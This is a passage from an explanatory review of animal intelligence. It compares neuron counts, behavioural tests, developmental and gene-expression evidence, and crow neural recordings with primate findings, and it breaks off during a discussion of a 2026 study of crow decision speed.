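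Dense packing narrows the gap in neuron counts between birds and apes but doesn't close it. Güntürkün and colleagues put the number of pallial neurons at 1.28 billion in the kea, 1.2 billion in the raven and 7.4 billion in the chimpanzee. The chimpanzee's brain is about 25 times as large as the raven's, but it has only about six times as many pallial neurons.

Birds may be able to sustain so many neurons because each one uses little energy. Kaya von Eugen and colleagues used glucose tracking to measure how much each gram of pigeon brain tissue consumed. According to Scientific American, they then used the 2016 density figures to calculate consumption per neuron, which was about a third of the mammalian average. This was surprising because Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, had found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40%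 across six species of rodents and primates. Von Eugen says in *Bird neurons use three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (2022) that the small size of bird neurons can't account for the whole difference. Low energy use per neuron doesn't explain why crows generalize better than pigeons, though, because the experiment measured it in pigeons.

### Associative neurons in crows

Ströckens and colleagues wanted to know whether clever birds have more neurons in their associative areas in particular. They treated two regions, the mesopallium and the nidopallium, as associative and the hyperpallium as mostly sensory. The ostrich was the critical comparison because it has the largest brain of any living bird but no reputation for intelligence. These are their averages for one hemisphere, from four birds of each species, with the two associative regions added together:

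| Species | Weight of pallium (g) | Pallial neurons (millions) | Associative neurons (millions) | Hyperpallial neurons (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | 0.35 | 40 | 31 | 5 |
| Chicken | 0.43 | 62 | 46 | 9 |
| Ostrich | 7.5 | 208 | 124 | 61 |
| Hooded crow | 2.3 | 302 | 238 | 50 |
| Carrion crow | 2.1 | 336 | 272 | 49 |
| Rook | 2.1 | 409 | 330 | 63 |

The three corvids have roughly two to three times as many associative neurons as the ostrich, but about the same number in the hyperpallium. This fits the idea that associative neurons matter most. The ostrich's pallium weighs more than three times as much as a crow's, so brain weight can be misleading.

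The comparison with pigeons is less informative. Associative neurons make up a similar share of pallial neurons in pigeons (78%) and corvids (about 80%), so corvids' lead is similar on both counts. They have about 8 to 11 times as many associative neurons as pigeons and about 8 to 10 times as many pallial neurons overall. Either difference could explain why corvids generalize better. Only the ostrich separates the two explanations, and nobody had run cognitive experiments on ostriches. Ströckens and colleagues infer that ostriches are unremarkable because none of 2,608 reports covering 1,018 bird species described an ostrich innovating. A transfer test with ostriches would be much better evidence.

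The team also did not separately count neurons in the NCL, the region that works most like the prefrontal cortex, because its borders are hard to see without chemical analysis. So the figures don't show whether crows have extra neurons there.

Ströckens and colleagues estimate that a chimpanzee's prefrontal cortex has just under 300 million neurons per hemisphere, which is close to the corvid figures. But the corvid figures cover all of two large regions, including some sensory areas, while the chimpanzee figure excludes the many associative neurons outside the prefrontal cortex. Güntürkün and colleagues concede that the comparison is "not entirely fair". The comparison can't show that crows and chimpanzees have similar numbers of associative neurons overall.

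### Self-control in 36 species

*The comparative science of "self-control"* describes two tasks that MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave to 567 animals from 36 species. In the cylinder task, an animal learned to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. The researchers then replaced the tube with a transparent one, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall. In the other task, the animal saw food go into one container repeatedly and then into a different one, and failed if it searched the first container. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success.

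The sample consisted of 23 primates, 6 other mammals and 7 birds, so it revealed little about animals in general. *Self-control has a social role in primates* points out that MacLean and colleagues found a significant correlation with brain size only among monkeys and apes. Among the other mammals, the *p*-value was 0.71, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong about 71% of the time. With so few of these species, the analysis could have missed a real relationship.

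Later results from corvids did not fit this pattern. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) gave 25 birds ten trials each of the cylinder task. The ravens succeeded on every trial, as chimpanzees had. Jackdaws averaged 97% and New Caledonian crows 92%. Gorillas, whose brains are about 94 times as large as a jackdaw's, had scored 94%.

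Among the ten bird species the two teams tested, those with larger brains did tend to score higher. One way to reconcile these results is to count neurons instead of measuring volume, and the 2016 commentary *Bird brains* welcomed the new counts for this reason. But parrots don't fit this explanation. In *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, they averaged 45% on the cylinder task, even though their brains are similar in size and neuron density to those of the crows and ravens. Neuron number may be a poor predictor of self-control, or the cylinder task may not measure self-control well.

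There are good reasons to doubt the cylinder task. An animal with little experience of transparent surfaces may hit the tube because it doesn't know the wall is there. Kabadayi and colleagues' corvids had been familiar with transparent objects since they were young. Four of the seven bird species in the earlier study improved over the ten trials, which suggests that they were still learning about the tube. One of these, the orange-winged amazon, averaged about 51%. Two birds of this species passed the relational matching test, so a low cylinder score is compatible with good transfer.

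An animal's body and habits also affect how well it does on these tests. A bird has to put its head into the tube, while an ape can keep watching the food as it reaches in with a hand. On the task with the moved food, New Caledonian crows did significantly better after training in following human hands, so an animal that rarely watches people is at a disadvantage. Researchers have compared bears, cats and other carnivores using a puzzle box, which presumably favours dexterous paws. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* reports that species with larger brains tended to do better at opening one, but its main criticism is that few cognitive tests allow comparison across species.

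### Innovation in 111 kinds of birds

Güntürkün and colleagues also cite an analysis of 111 bird species in which the number of pallial neurons was the best predictor of "complex cognition". The researchers measured something narrower than this phrase suggests, the number of published reports of wild birds eating new foods or using new feeding techniques, from a database of more than 4,400 reports. They excluded owls, which are hard to observe at night, and corrected for how much ornithologists had studied each species.

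Bird species with more pallial neurons innovated more, and the number of neurons in the brainstem was a weaker predictor. Species with more densely packed neurons innovated less, probably because density tends to fall as bird brains get larger. So density seems to help only by fitting more neurons into a small head.

Innovation is a closer measure of flexible intelligence than success on the transparent-tube test, because it involves new solutions to everyday problems. But the reports rarely show how a bird found its solution, and a bird that pecks at everything will sometimes discover new foods even if it generalizes poorly.

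Correlations of this kind are also weakened statistically because related species are not independent data points. Suppose researchers plot ten species of crow and ten species of pigeon, and find that the species with more neurons innovate more. If the ancestor of the crows already had many neurons and innovated often, its ten descendants may simply have inherited both traits. The plot would then contain little more than a single comparison between crows and pigeons, rather than 20 independent pieces of evidence, and any other difference between the two families, such as diet, would fit it equally well.

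To deal with this, researchers use models that account for the resemblance between close relatives. In effect, they check whether lineages that gained neurons also became more innovative than their relatives. Both the 111-species analysis and the self-control study included such a correction. It prevents researchers from counting the same evolutionary change many times, but it can't rule out other causes that changed along with neuron number. For example, in some of the most innovative groups of birds, species with more pallial neurons also take longer to grow up after hatching. A long youth may allow the brain to grow more neurons and also give the bird more time to learn.

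The choice of variables can also affect the result. Pika and colleagues mention this as a standing criticism of attempts to link brain size to function, along with the problems of testing many correlations at once.

### Large brains in solitary animals

The claim about scale is hard to apply to octopuses because it is unclear whether to count the neurons in their arms. Most of an octopus's 500 million neurons are there, and its central brain has fewer than the roughly 80 million in a pigeon's pallium. If the arm neurons only handle touch and movement, an octopus should be less flexible than a pigeon. If they also help to solve problems, such as easing a box through a hole, its effective neuron count is much higher. Honeybees are a further problem for any simple threshold, since they transferred the same/different rule with fewer than a million neurons.

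Comparisons among cephalopods have so far used brain size. *Octopus Brains Defy a Long-Held Rule About Why Animals Evolve Intelligence* (Cockerill, 2026) describes an analysis of 79 species by the anthropologist Kiran Basava and colleagues. Species that live on the sea floor or in shallow water tended to have larger brains, and habitat explained brain size better than social life did. This is evidence against the view that large brains evolve mainly to manage complex social groups, at least outside the vertebrates. Basava and colleagues caution that correlations alone can't separate causes from consequences. They also studied why large brains evolve, not whether species with larger brains generalize better.

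### A survey of matched birds and monkeys

The most direct way to compare how bird and primate brains are organized is to find a bird and a primate with about the same number of neurons. Tegan McCaslin's *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, used two pairs matched by whole-brain neuron count. It paired the blue-and-yellow macaw (3.1 billion) with the squirrel monkey (3.2 billion), and the grey parrot (1.6 billion) with the owl monkey (1.5 billion).

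McCaslin searched journals for accounts of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild. She wrote summaries that hid, where possible, whether the animal was a bird or a primate, and participants rated the "cognitive complexity" of the behaviour. The 83 participants were apparently 77 online workers who had understood the instructions and a panel of six that included McCaslin.

The online workers considered tool use the most informative category, and the macaw and the squirrel monkey beat the other two animals in it by more than 3.5 points. No gap in any other category exceeded 1.5. When the categories were weighted by importance, the two animals with more neurons scored higher, and neither birds nor primates did better overall. McCaslin concludes that the results weakly support equal ability in birds and primates with equal numbers of neurons, and don't support the idea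 that either brain plan is greatly superior.

This evidence is weak. McCaslin calls the method noisy and notes that nobody has validated it against other measures of animal intelligence. The comparison covers only four groups of animals, and the result depends heavily on the lack of reports of wild grey parrots and owl monkeys using tools. Both are less well studied than squirrel monkeys, and grey parrots do use tools around people. McCaslin also excluded experiments with trained animals, so the grey parrot Alex's success with new objects did not count. The method therefore gave a low rating to grey parrots, which have produced some of the best evidence of transfer in any bird.

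Matching animals by whole-brain neuron count also creates a problem for the theory that pallial neurons matter most. Parrots have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium, so they probably had more pallial neurons than the monkeys they were paired with. If the theory is right, the parrots should have outperformed the monkeys. The survey is too imprecise to be strong evidence against the theory, but matching animals by pallial or associative neurons would test it better.

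### Why number may not be enough

Even a perfect correlation between neuron number and intelligence would not show that number is sufficient, because brains change in other ways as they grow. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* explains that growth pushes neurons in different areas further apart, which makes reorganization necessary and can make the brain more modular. A larger brain might therefore perform better because of its organization. Researchers cannot enlarge an animal's brain while keeping its design fixed, as they can with an artificial network.

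A dispute about dinosaurs shows the risk of inferring intelligence from neuron number alone. In 2023, Suzana Herculano-Houzel used estimated neuron numbers to argue that *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared key cognitive features with monkeys and apes. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, reply that neuron numbers rise with body mass in birds and mammals, so a very large dinosaur could have had many neurons without being exceptionally clever. They add that some small-brained fish have shown abilities comparable to those of primates.

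Body mass might also help explain why the chimpanzee has so many more pallial neurons than the raven, if a larger body takes more neurons to run. *Bird brains* raises another possibility, that tightly packed neurons communicate faster. Neither idea has been worked out well enough to account for a sixfold difference. If ravens and chimpanzees are equally flexible, the number of pallial neurons can't determine flexibility across brain plans. If chimpanzees are more flexible, harder tests should show it, but the cylinder task can't because both species already score 100%.

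## Genes and development: how independent the origins were

Crows and apes provide two pieces of evidence that flexible intelligence needs a certain brain circuit if each lineage evolved it separately, but only one if both inherited it from their common ancestor. Similarly, we learn more about a math problem when two students find the same unusual proof independently than when both copy it from a friend.

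Biologists compare how brains develop in living animals and which genes their neurons express, because nobody can examine the brain of an animal that lived about 320 million years ago.

### Circuits or embryos

In the 1960s, the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten mapped circuits in the dorsal ventricular ridge, the lower part of the bird pallium, and found that they resembled circuits in the neocortex. As Quanta Magazine recounts, Karten concluded in 1969 that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. A few decades later, the anatomist Luis Puelles compared embryos and reached the opposite conclusion, because the ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium. Puelles's scheme has four parts:

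| Part of the embryonic pallium | Main result in mammals | Main result in birds |
|---|---|---|
| Medial | Hippocampus | Hippocampus |
| Dorsal | Neocortex | Hyperpallium |
| Lateral | Claustrum (a thin sheet under the cortex) and insular cortex | Mesopallium |
| Ventral | Piriform cortex, which processes smell, and part of the amygdala | Nidopallium, including the NCL |

On this scheme, the NCL's inherited counterparts are the piriform cortex and the amygdala, which is best known for its role in emotion. The NCL and the prefrontal cortex would then have evolved similar functions independently. On Karten's view, however, the two regions might contain cells descended from the same ancestral type.

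Biologists still disagree about the four-division scheme. *Evolution of Pallial Areas and Networks Involved in Sociality* uses six divisions, and *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* describes a long-standing debate about the number.

Early gene studies gave mixed results. Suzuki and Hirata (2014), in *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium*, note that chickens have neurons that use the same genes as particular layers of the neocortex, which favours Karten's view. But *The chick pallium displays divergent expression patterns of chick orthologues* examined six genes typical of the deep layers and found only two active in the regions predicted from the circuits.

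### The order in which neurons form

In February 2025, three teams published related studies in *Science*. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues) compared chicks, mice and geckos. All three animals have sensory circuits with three types of excitatory neurons, which activate other cells. Input cells receive signals from the thalamus, integrating cells combine them, and output cells send the result out of the pallium.

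To find out when each kind forms, the researchers injected embryos with a chemical that cells absorb as they copy their DNA. Neurons that formed soon after the injection kept the label, so the researchers could later see where they had settled. They compared the results with what biologists already knew about mice:

| Circuit | Part of the embryonic pallium | First neurons to form in the circuit |
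|---|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | Dorsal | Output cells |
| Gecko dorsal cortex | Dorsal | Output cells |
| Chick hyperpallium | Dorsal | No fixed order |
| Chick dorsal ventricular ridge | Ventral | Input cells |
| Gecko dorsal ventricular ridge | Ventral | Input cells |

The chick's ridge therefore differs from the neocortex in where its circuit forms and in what order. A single mouse stem cell can produce every kind of excitatory neuron in the circuit, while a chick needs at least two stem cells in different places.

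One result fits shared inheritance better than independent origin. The gecko's dorsal cortex and the mouse's neocortex grow from the same embryonic region, and both form output cells first. Their common ancestor may have had a similar dorsal circuit, and its development may have later changed in birds. But the gecko data come from only eight embryos, too few for statistical tests.

The case for separate origins also depends on the assumption that homologous circuits must develop in similar ways. An inherited circuit could keep its adult wiring while its embryonic development changes. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because they know of no brain circuit accepted as homologous whose development differs so much between species. The circuits of the cerebellum, for example, form in much the same order in the mammals, birds and reptiles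 that researchers have compared.

The common ancestor of birds and mammals lived after its lineage had split from that of amphibians, so the absence of such circuits in amphibians doesn't on its own show whether that ancestor had them. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues point out that nobody has described such circuits in amphibians, and they take this as a sign of separate origins. Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, note that amphibians lack neurons like those of the neocortex and conclude that such neurons probably arose in the common ancestor of birds and mammals.

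### Which neurons match

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues used single-cell RNA sequencing, which shows which genes are active in each cell, to compare 3,123 early-forming neurons from chicks with an equal number from mice. A computer sorted the combined set into groups of similar cells. Four of the six groups of excitatory neurons came almost entirely from one species. The four groups of inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other cells, were all more mixed.

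Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, reached a similar conclusion from a much larger sample. They sequenced 91,829 cells from adult chickens and compared them with cells from lizards and mice. Nearly every inhibitory neuron type in the chicken had a clear counterpart in the mouse, though sometimes in a different location. One type that mice have in a small part of the amygdala is spread throughout the chicken's pallium.

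Excitatory neurons in the hippocampus also matched well, but most excitatory neurons elsewhere did not. In the nidopallium, the neurons that receive sensory signals from the thalamus most resembled neurons in the mouse's piriform cortex. In embryos, nidopallial neurons as a whole most resembled those of the developing amygdala, piriform cortex and a neighbouring area, as Puelles's scheme predicts. Some neurons in the hyperpallium, however, seemed homologous to neurons in the middle layers of the neocortex.

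The two studies disagree about whether birds have a counterpart to intermediate progenitors, cells that divide to produce extra neurons and help the neocortex grow large. Zaremba and colleagues found a clear match in chicks, though the chick cells probably divide less. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found no clear counterpart at the early stages they sampled, but say these cells may matter more later in development. If birds and mammals inherited these cells from a common ancestor, crows and apes may have high neuron counts partly because they share this way of producing neurons.

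Zaremba and colleagues also found that adult cells can resemble each other without sharing an origin. The chicken's nidopallium and hyperpallium grow from different parts of the embryo, and their young neurons use different genes, but several types of adult neuron are almost indistinguishable between the two regions. Migration is an unlikely explanation, since earlier experiments that tracked cells in embryos found none moving between the regions. The researchers suspect that the increase in sensory input after hatching completes the neurons' convergence. A 2013 review, *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins*, had already discussed the idea that the two regions came to use similar genetic programs independently.

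If two regions of one brain can become this similar, regions in two species can too. Similar adult neurons in a crow and an ape would therefore be weak evidence that both species inherited them from a common ancestor.

Bradley Colquitt and colleagues (2021) found another example in the neurons that control song in songbirds, including some in the nidopallium. The excitatory neurons looked much like neurons of the neocortex when compared by all their active genes, but were closer to neurons of the amygdala and piriform cortex when compared by the regulatory genes that help to set a cell's identity. This is what we would expect if neurons from the ventral pallium had come to function like those of the neocortex.

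### Chicken DNA in mouse neurons

Hecker and colleagues compared enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that help switch genes on in particular kinds of cell. Proteins called transcription factors bind to short sequences within enhancers, and the combination of these sequences is characteristic of the kind of cell in which the enhancer works.

The researchers trained separate deep-learning models on DNA from mouse, human and chicken brains to predict cell type from sequence alone. They then tested the mouse and human models, which had not been trained on chicken DNA, on the 100 most distinctive stretches of DNA from each type of chicken cell. The models matched non-neuronal cells almost one to one and also did well on inhibitory neurons. They classified excitatory neurons as excitatory, but matched particular types much more loosely.

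The best matches fit neither side of the old dispute. Neurons in the mesopallium most resembled those in the deepest layers of the neocortex. But they connect more like upper-layer neurons and, in Puelles's scheme, come from a different embryonic region than the neocortex.

Hecker and colleagues then attached chicken enhancers to a gene for a fluorescent protein and put them into mice. An enhancer from a type of neuron found in the nidopallium and hyperpallium made neurons glow in the upper layers of the neocortex and in the piriform cortex, as the models had predicted. An enhancer from the mesopallium gave a less convincing result, with a faint glow in the deep layers and a strong one in the hippocampus and thalamus. The stronger glow may have come from the virus that carried the DNA, which often produces this pattern.

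Mouse neurons can still use at least one chicken enhancer. This shows that birds and mammals share some of the machinery for controlling genes, but not that their circuits have a common origin.

### Deep homology

Biologists use the term deep homology for the reuse of inherited genes in organs that evolved separately. Eyes are the standard example. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, but both use versions of a gene called *Pax6* to build them. Switching on the mouse version in a fruit fly can make the fly grow extra eyes.

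*Pax6* also helps to build the pallium. In *Comparison of genes involved in brain development*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared this gene and several others that shape the forebrain across 500 vertebrate species. They found no obvious variation in gene duplication or loss, in the order of neighbouring genes, or in signs of natural selection. Differences between a crow's pallium and an ape's may therefore depend more on when and where such genes are active than on which ones each animal has.

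Deep homology could explain why birds and mammals are more alike in their enhancers than in how their circuits develop. Hecker and colleagues suggest that the two groups' common ancestor already had enhancer combinations like those in the neocortex, and that its descendants modified them or used them in different cells.

In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, who co-wrote the study of chicks, mice and geckos, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which work in similar ways but develop very differently in the embryo. Birds and bats inherited their forelimbs from a common ancestor, and each lineage independently turned them into wings. Similarly, two brain regions can contain inherited cells and use inherited genes even if their circuits evolved separately.

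This may be why experts still disagree about who was right in the old dispute. Quanta Magazine reports that Maria Tosches, who wrote a commentary on the studies for *Science*, thinks Puelles was right. Onur Güntürkün thinks the findings fit Karten's ideas better, and Fernando García-Moreno, who led the study of chicks, mice and geckos, thinks both were right.

### What the octopus inherited

The octopus shares much less with vertebrates, but it did not evolve neurons from scratch. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* reports 42 cell types among 17,081 cells sequenced from one-day-old octopuses. Octopus neurons use many of the same chemical messengers as ours, including glutamate, acetylcholine, dopamine and serotonin. Glia, the supporting cells of the nervous system, share a pattern of gene activity in octopuses, flies and mice.

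Other features seem more specific to the octopus. It has unusually many genes in certain families, including the protocadherins, which help neurons connect in other animals with complex brains. Several types of octopus neuron express distinctive combinations of these genes. The extra genes may have helped the octopus evolve a greater variety of neurons, although nobody has shown that they make its behavior more flexible.

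Genes related to learning and memory are especially active in the octopus's vertical lobe. Its cells may resemble insect Kenyon cells because the octopus and the fly inherited this cell type from a common ancestor, or because they independently reused the same genes for similar functions. The chicken's nidopallium and hyperpallium show that resemblance alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The octopus data also come from hatchlings, whose brains have about a thousandth as many cells as an adult's.

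Molluscs and insects are more closely related to each other than either is to vertebrates, so even if these cells have a common origin, they could have arisen after the split from the vertebrate line. In that case, the octopus would be no less independent of the crow, but it would be less independent of the honeybee. This matters because the octopus and the honeybee are both examples of learning without a vertebrate forebrain.

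### Counting the separate inventions

The evidence from chickens, mice and young octopuses supports a rough division:

| Feature | Crows and apes | Octopuses and vertebrates |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons and major chemical messengers | Inherited | Inherited |
| Centralized brain | Inherited | Probably separate |
| Pallium and hippocampus | Inherited | Absent in octopuses |
| Types of inhibitory neuron | Mostly inherited | Unknown |
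| Circuits of the dorsal ventricular ridge and the neocortex | Probably separate | No known octopus counterpart |
| NCL and prefrontal cortex | Probably separate | No known octopus counterpart |
| Vertical lobe | Absent in both | Probably separate from any vertebrate structure |

The entry for the NCL is less certain than the one for the circuits, because none of the three *Science* studies compared the NCL directly with the prefrontal cortex. It rests mainly on the different embryonic origins of the nidopallium and the neocortex. Crows and parrots should not count as two separate origins of the NCL, because crocodiles also have one, and both groups of birds probably inherited theirs from an ancestor they share with crocodiles.

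Whether a circuit evolved separately is also a different question from whether intelligence did. Chickens and geckos have three-part sensory circuits, so these circuits evolved long before crows did and are not enough to produce a crow's abilities. A better reason to think that flexible intelligence evolved separately in crows and apes is that so many of their relatives seem to lack it. If their common ancestor had it, many lineages must have lost it.

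These findings don't affect the argument that flexible intelligence can exist without layered associative cortex, because that argument doesn't depend on separate origins. They do weaken the inference that features shared by intelligent species are necessary for intelligence. For example, crows and apes have similar inhibitory neurons, but both inherited them from a common ancestor. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues suggest that these neurons have changed so little because they are crucial to the circuits. That may be true, but evolution can also preserve a feature because too many other parts have come to depend on it, even if a different design would have worked from the start.

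The similar circuits are better evidence, since birds and mammals probably evolved them separately. But both lineages inherited a pallium, the same inhibitory neurons and many of the same genetic controls. This shared inheritance may have made similar circuits more likely to evolve, so the convergence is better evidence about good designs for vertebrate brains than about what every learning system needs. Estimates of how readily flexible intelligence evolves should therefore count crows and apes as more than one case but less than two fully independent ones. The octopus is closer to a fully independent case, if further tests confirm that its intelligence is flexible enough to count.

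## Recordings from neurons during flexible behaviour

The NCL and the prefrontal cortex probably evolved separately, and their cells are arranged very differently. If neurons in both regions respond similarly during the same task, different structures can probably perform similar computations. To test this, researchers place electrodes beside individual neurons and count how often each one fires while the animal performs the task. Most such recordings in crows come from Andreas Nieder's laboratory at the University of Tübingen, usually from two birds at a time.

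### Neurons that follow a rule

Veit and Nieder (2013), in *Abstract rule neurons in the endbrain support intelligent behaviour in corvid songbirds*, trained two carrion crows to switch between two rules. Each trial had three steps:

1. The crow saw a sample picture for half a second and then waited for one second.
2. It saw or heard a cue. A blue circle or a rising tone meant that it should choose the matching picture, while a red circle or a burst of noise meant that it should choose the other one.
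3. After another second, two pictures appeared and the crow pecked one of them.

The crows chose correctly on about 91% of trials. They did just as well in a transfer session of 420 trials, each with a sample and a non-matching picture they had never seen, so they had learned general rules rather than responses to particular pictures.

Giving each rule two cues from different senses helped to distinguish neurons that encoded the rule from those that responded only to a cue. A neuron that responds only to blue, for example, should not respond to the rising tone. Of the 336 neurons that Veit and Nieder recorded in the NCL, 68 (20%) fired at different rates under the two rules, whichever cue the crow had received. Half of these fired more for "match" and half for "nonmatch". This activity can't have been preparation for a peck to the left or right, because the crow did not yet know where the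 correct picture would appear.

When a crow followed the wrong rule, the activity of these neurons differed less between the rules. A program trained to read the rule from this activity on correct trials tended to pick the opposite rule on error trials, as the crow had. This links the neurons to the crow's choices. It doesn't fully rule out that the neurons encode groups of cues, such as "blue circle or rising tone", rather than the rules themselves, because a crow that mistook one cue for another would make the same errors.

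Any brain or machine that passes this test must store something equivalent to the rule, because the cue is gone by the time the pictures appear. Some part of the crow's brain should therefore carry this information, so the more informative finding is that single neurons in the NCL carry it, as they do in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. Recordings alone can't show that the crow needs these neurons, but Veit and Nieder cite pigeon experiments in which damage to the NCL impaired abilities such as working memory and reversal learning.

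### Categories that change with retraining

In *Categorical representation of abstract spatial magnitudes in the executive telencephalon of crows*, Wagener and Nieder (2023) taught two crows to sort lines of six lengths into "short" and "long". The boundary was arbitrary, so the crows could learn it only from feedback. They were right on about 87% of trials, and their answers changed abruptly at the boundary even though length increased gradually.

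Of 449 neurons in the NCL, 134 (30%) fired differently for the two categories but about equally for all lengths within a category. The researchers then retrained one of the crows to sort the same lines into "short", "medium" and "long", and 128 (38%) of the 336 neurons they recorded distinguished the new categories.

To check whether the whole population had changed, Wagener and Nieder compared its pattern of activity for every pair of line lengths. A correlation of 1 would mean that two lengths produced identical patterns. If the neurons encode a set of categories, lengths in the same category should produce more similar patterns than lengths in different ones:

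| Crow's current task | Categories used in the analysis | Average correlation within a category | Average correlation between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories | Two | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Two categories | Three | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Three categories | Three | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Three categories | Two | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The difference was significant only when the analysis used the categories the crow was using at the time. Even with those categories, it disappeared in error trials. After two-category training, for example, the correlations in error trials were 0.41 within a category and 0.39 between categories.

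The change after retraining is good evidence that how the NCL encodes the lines depends on the task and not just on what the crow sees. Similarly, when macaques learned to sort pictures that blended cats and dogs, neurons in their prefrontal cortex encoded the two categories. After the monkeys learned new category boundaries, the neurons encoded the new categories instead.

Only one crow went through the retraining, and the study doesn't show whether the same cells changed their responses or different cells took over. It also doesn't test robust generalization, since the crow practised on all six lengths. A computer program trained on the neurons' responses to one short and one long line classified responses to the other four with 78% accuracy. This shows familiar lines in the same category produced similar activity, but the crow might still have misjudged a line unlike any it had seen.

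### Numbers, time and the limits of memory

In another experiment, two crows learned to peck between one and five times to match either a number of dots or a written numeral. The Transmitter's *Number-associated neurons help crows link values to symbols* reports that 133 neurons in the NCL had a preferred number and that most of them responded similarly to dots and numerals. Three dots and the figure 3 look different, so these neurons seem to encode the quantity itself. But the crows learned the link between numeral and quantity through training, so this is not evidence that they transferred a number rule to unfamiliar symbols.

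Wagener and Nieder cite studies that found neurons with preferred numbers in crows with no training in number and in untrained ten-day-old chicks, so these neurons are not a sign of exceptional intelligence either. The finding that crow neurons connect such quantities with arbitrary signs is more unusual.

The NCL also tracks time. In *A neuronal correlate for time interval estimation in the crow's telencephalon*, Johnston, Kirschhock and Nieder trained two crows to wait at least 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds before responding, and found many NCL neurons tuned to particular intervals.

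All these tasks use working memory, which holds only a few items at once. In 2021, Lukas Hahn and colleagues recorded from the crow NCL during a test designed for monkeys. The animal sees several coloured squares, remembers them while they are hidden, and reports which one has changed colour. The more squares a crow had to remember, the less information its neurons carried about each. Güntürkün and colleagues describe this loss as very similar to that in the monkey prefrontal cortex.

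Hahn and colleagues attributed the loss to divisive normalization, in which a neuron's response to one item shrinks as the total input to the group rises. Suppose the response equals the neuron's own input divided by one plus the total input. A square with an input of 4 produces a response of 4/5, or 0.8, when it is alone. With two more squares of equal strength, the total input is 12 and the response falls to 4/13, or about 0.3. If random activity stays the same, the square's colour becomes harder to read from the neurons.

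A limit of this kind is better evidence of a shared computation than success is, because any animal must remember the colours to succeed at the task, but the task doesn't require its memory to fail in a particular way. *Bayesian integration mechanisms underlie numerical judgments in monkeys and crows* (Jannasch, 2026) similarly uses errors to compare how the two species judge numbers.

*Neuronal correlates of endogenous selective attention in the endbrain of crows* describes a similar test with three coloured squares. Two crows did very well when a cue marked the only square that could change, but without the cue they tended to focus on single locations. This complicates the comparison, because a crow that misses a change may have forgotten the colour or may never have attended to it.

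### How to decide from noisy evidence

In October 2026, Philipp Schmidbauer and Nieder published the first study of crows on the random-dot task, a standard test of decision-making in humans and monkeys. Some dots on a screen move together to the left or right while the rest move randomly, and the subject reports the overall direction. A driver in fog faces a similar problem, to use an example from the review *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making*. A single glimpse of a traffic light may mislead the driver, so it helps to keep looking, but that takes time.

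Evidence-accumulation models describe how to strike this balance. The decision-maker keeps a running total that starts at zero. Evidence for the correct answer pushes the total up at an average rate *v*, called the drift. Noise of size *s* jostles it up and down at random. The decision-maker chooses correctly if the total first reaches an upper bound, +*a*, and wrongly if it first reaches the lower bound, −*a*. The model gives:

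accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*/*s*²))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*/*s*²)

Here exp is the exponential function and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as the quantity in brackets grows.

If *a*, *v* and *s* all equal 1, accuracy is 88% and the mean time is 0.76. The total ends at +1 on 88% of trials and at −1 on 12%, so its average final value is 0.76. Because the noise averages out to zero, this value equals the drift multiplied by the mean time. The drift is 1, so the mean time is also 0.76.

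Lowering the bounds to ±0.66 halves the decision time to 0.38, but accuracy drops to 79% because noise more often pushes the total to the wrong bound. Doubling both *v* and *s*² also halves the time, but accuracy stays at 88% because the whole process runs twice as fast. So if crows really are twice as fast as monkeys and equally accurate, they must be gathering useful evidence faster, not just being less cautious.

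### Two crows and the moving dots

*Two Crows Took a Classic Psychology Test* (Cockerill, 2026) describes the experiment. Two male carrion crows watched the dots, taking as long as they liked, then pecked a target on the left or right and got a mealworm if they were correct. Each had more than 100 training sessions before the researchers collected the main data.

The crows responded in about 235 milliseconds on average, roughly half the time monkeys and humans took in earlier studies. Daily Baltic's *Carrion crows make decisions twice as fast as primates* (2026) reports that the crows were right on 56 to 57% of trials when only 3% of the dots moved together, and on nearly 100% when the direction was clear.

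These scores roughly fit the model. An accuracy of 56.5% when 3% of the dots move together means that 2*av*/*s*² is about 0.26. If drift rises in proportion to that share, 2*av*/*s*² should be about 4.4 at 50%, which gives an accuracy of 99%. The same figures imply that the decision itself should take about 2.2 times as long at 3% as at 50%.

Schmidbauer and Nieder then implanted electrodes in the NCL and recorded 248 neurons while the crows did the task. About 70 milliseconds after the dots began to move, activity started to differ between the two directions. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover Crows Make Decisions Twice As Fast as Humans* (2026), this activity then rose gradually to a threshold associated with the decision.

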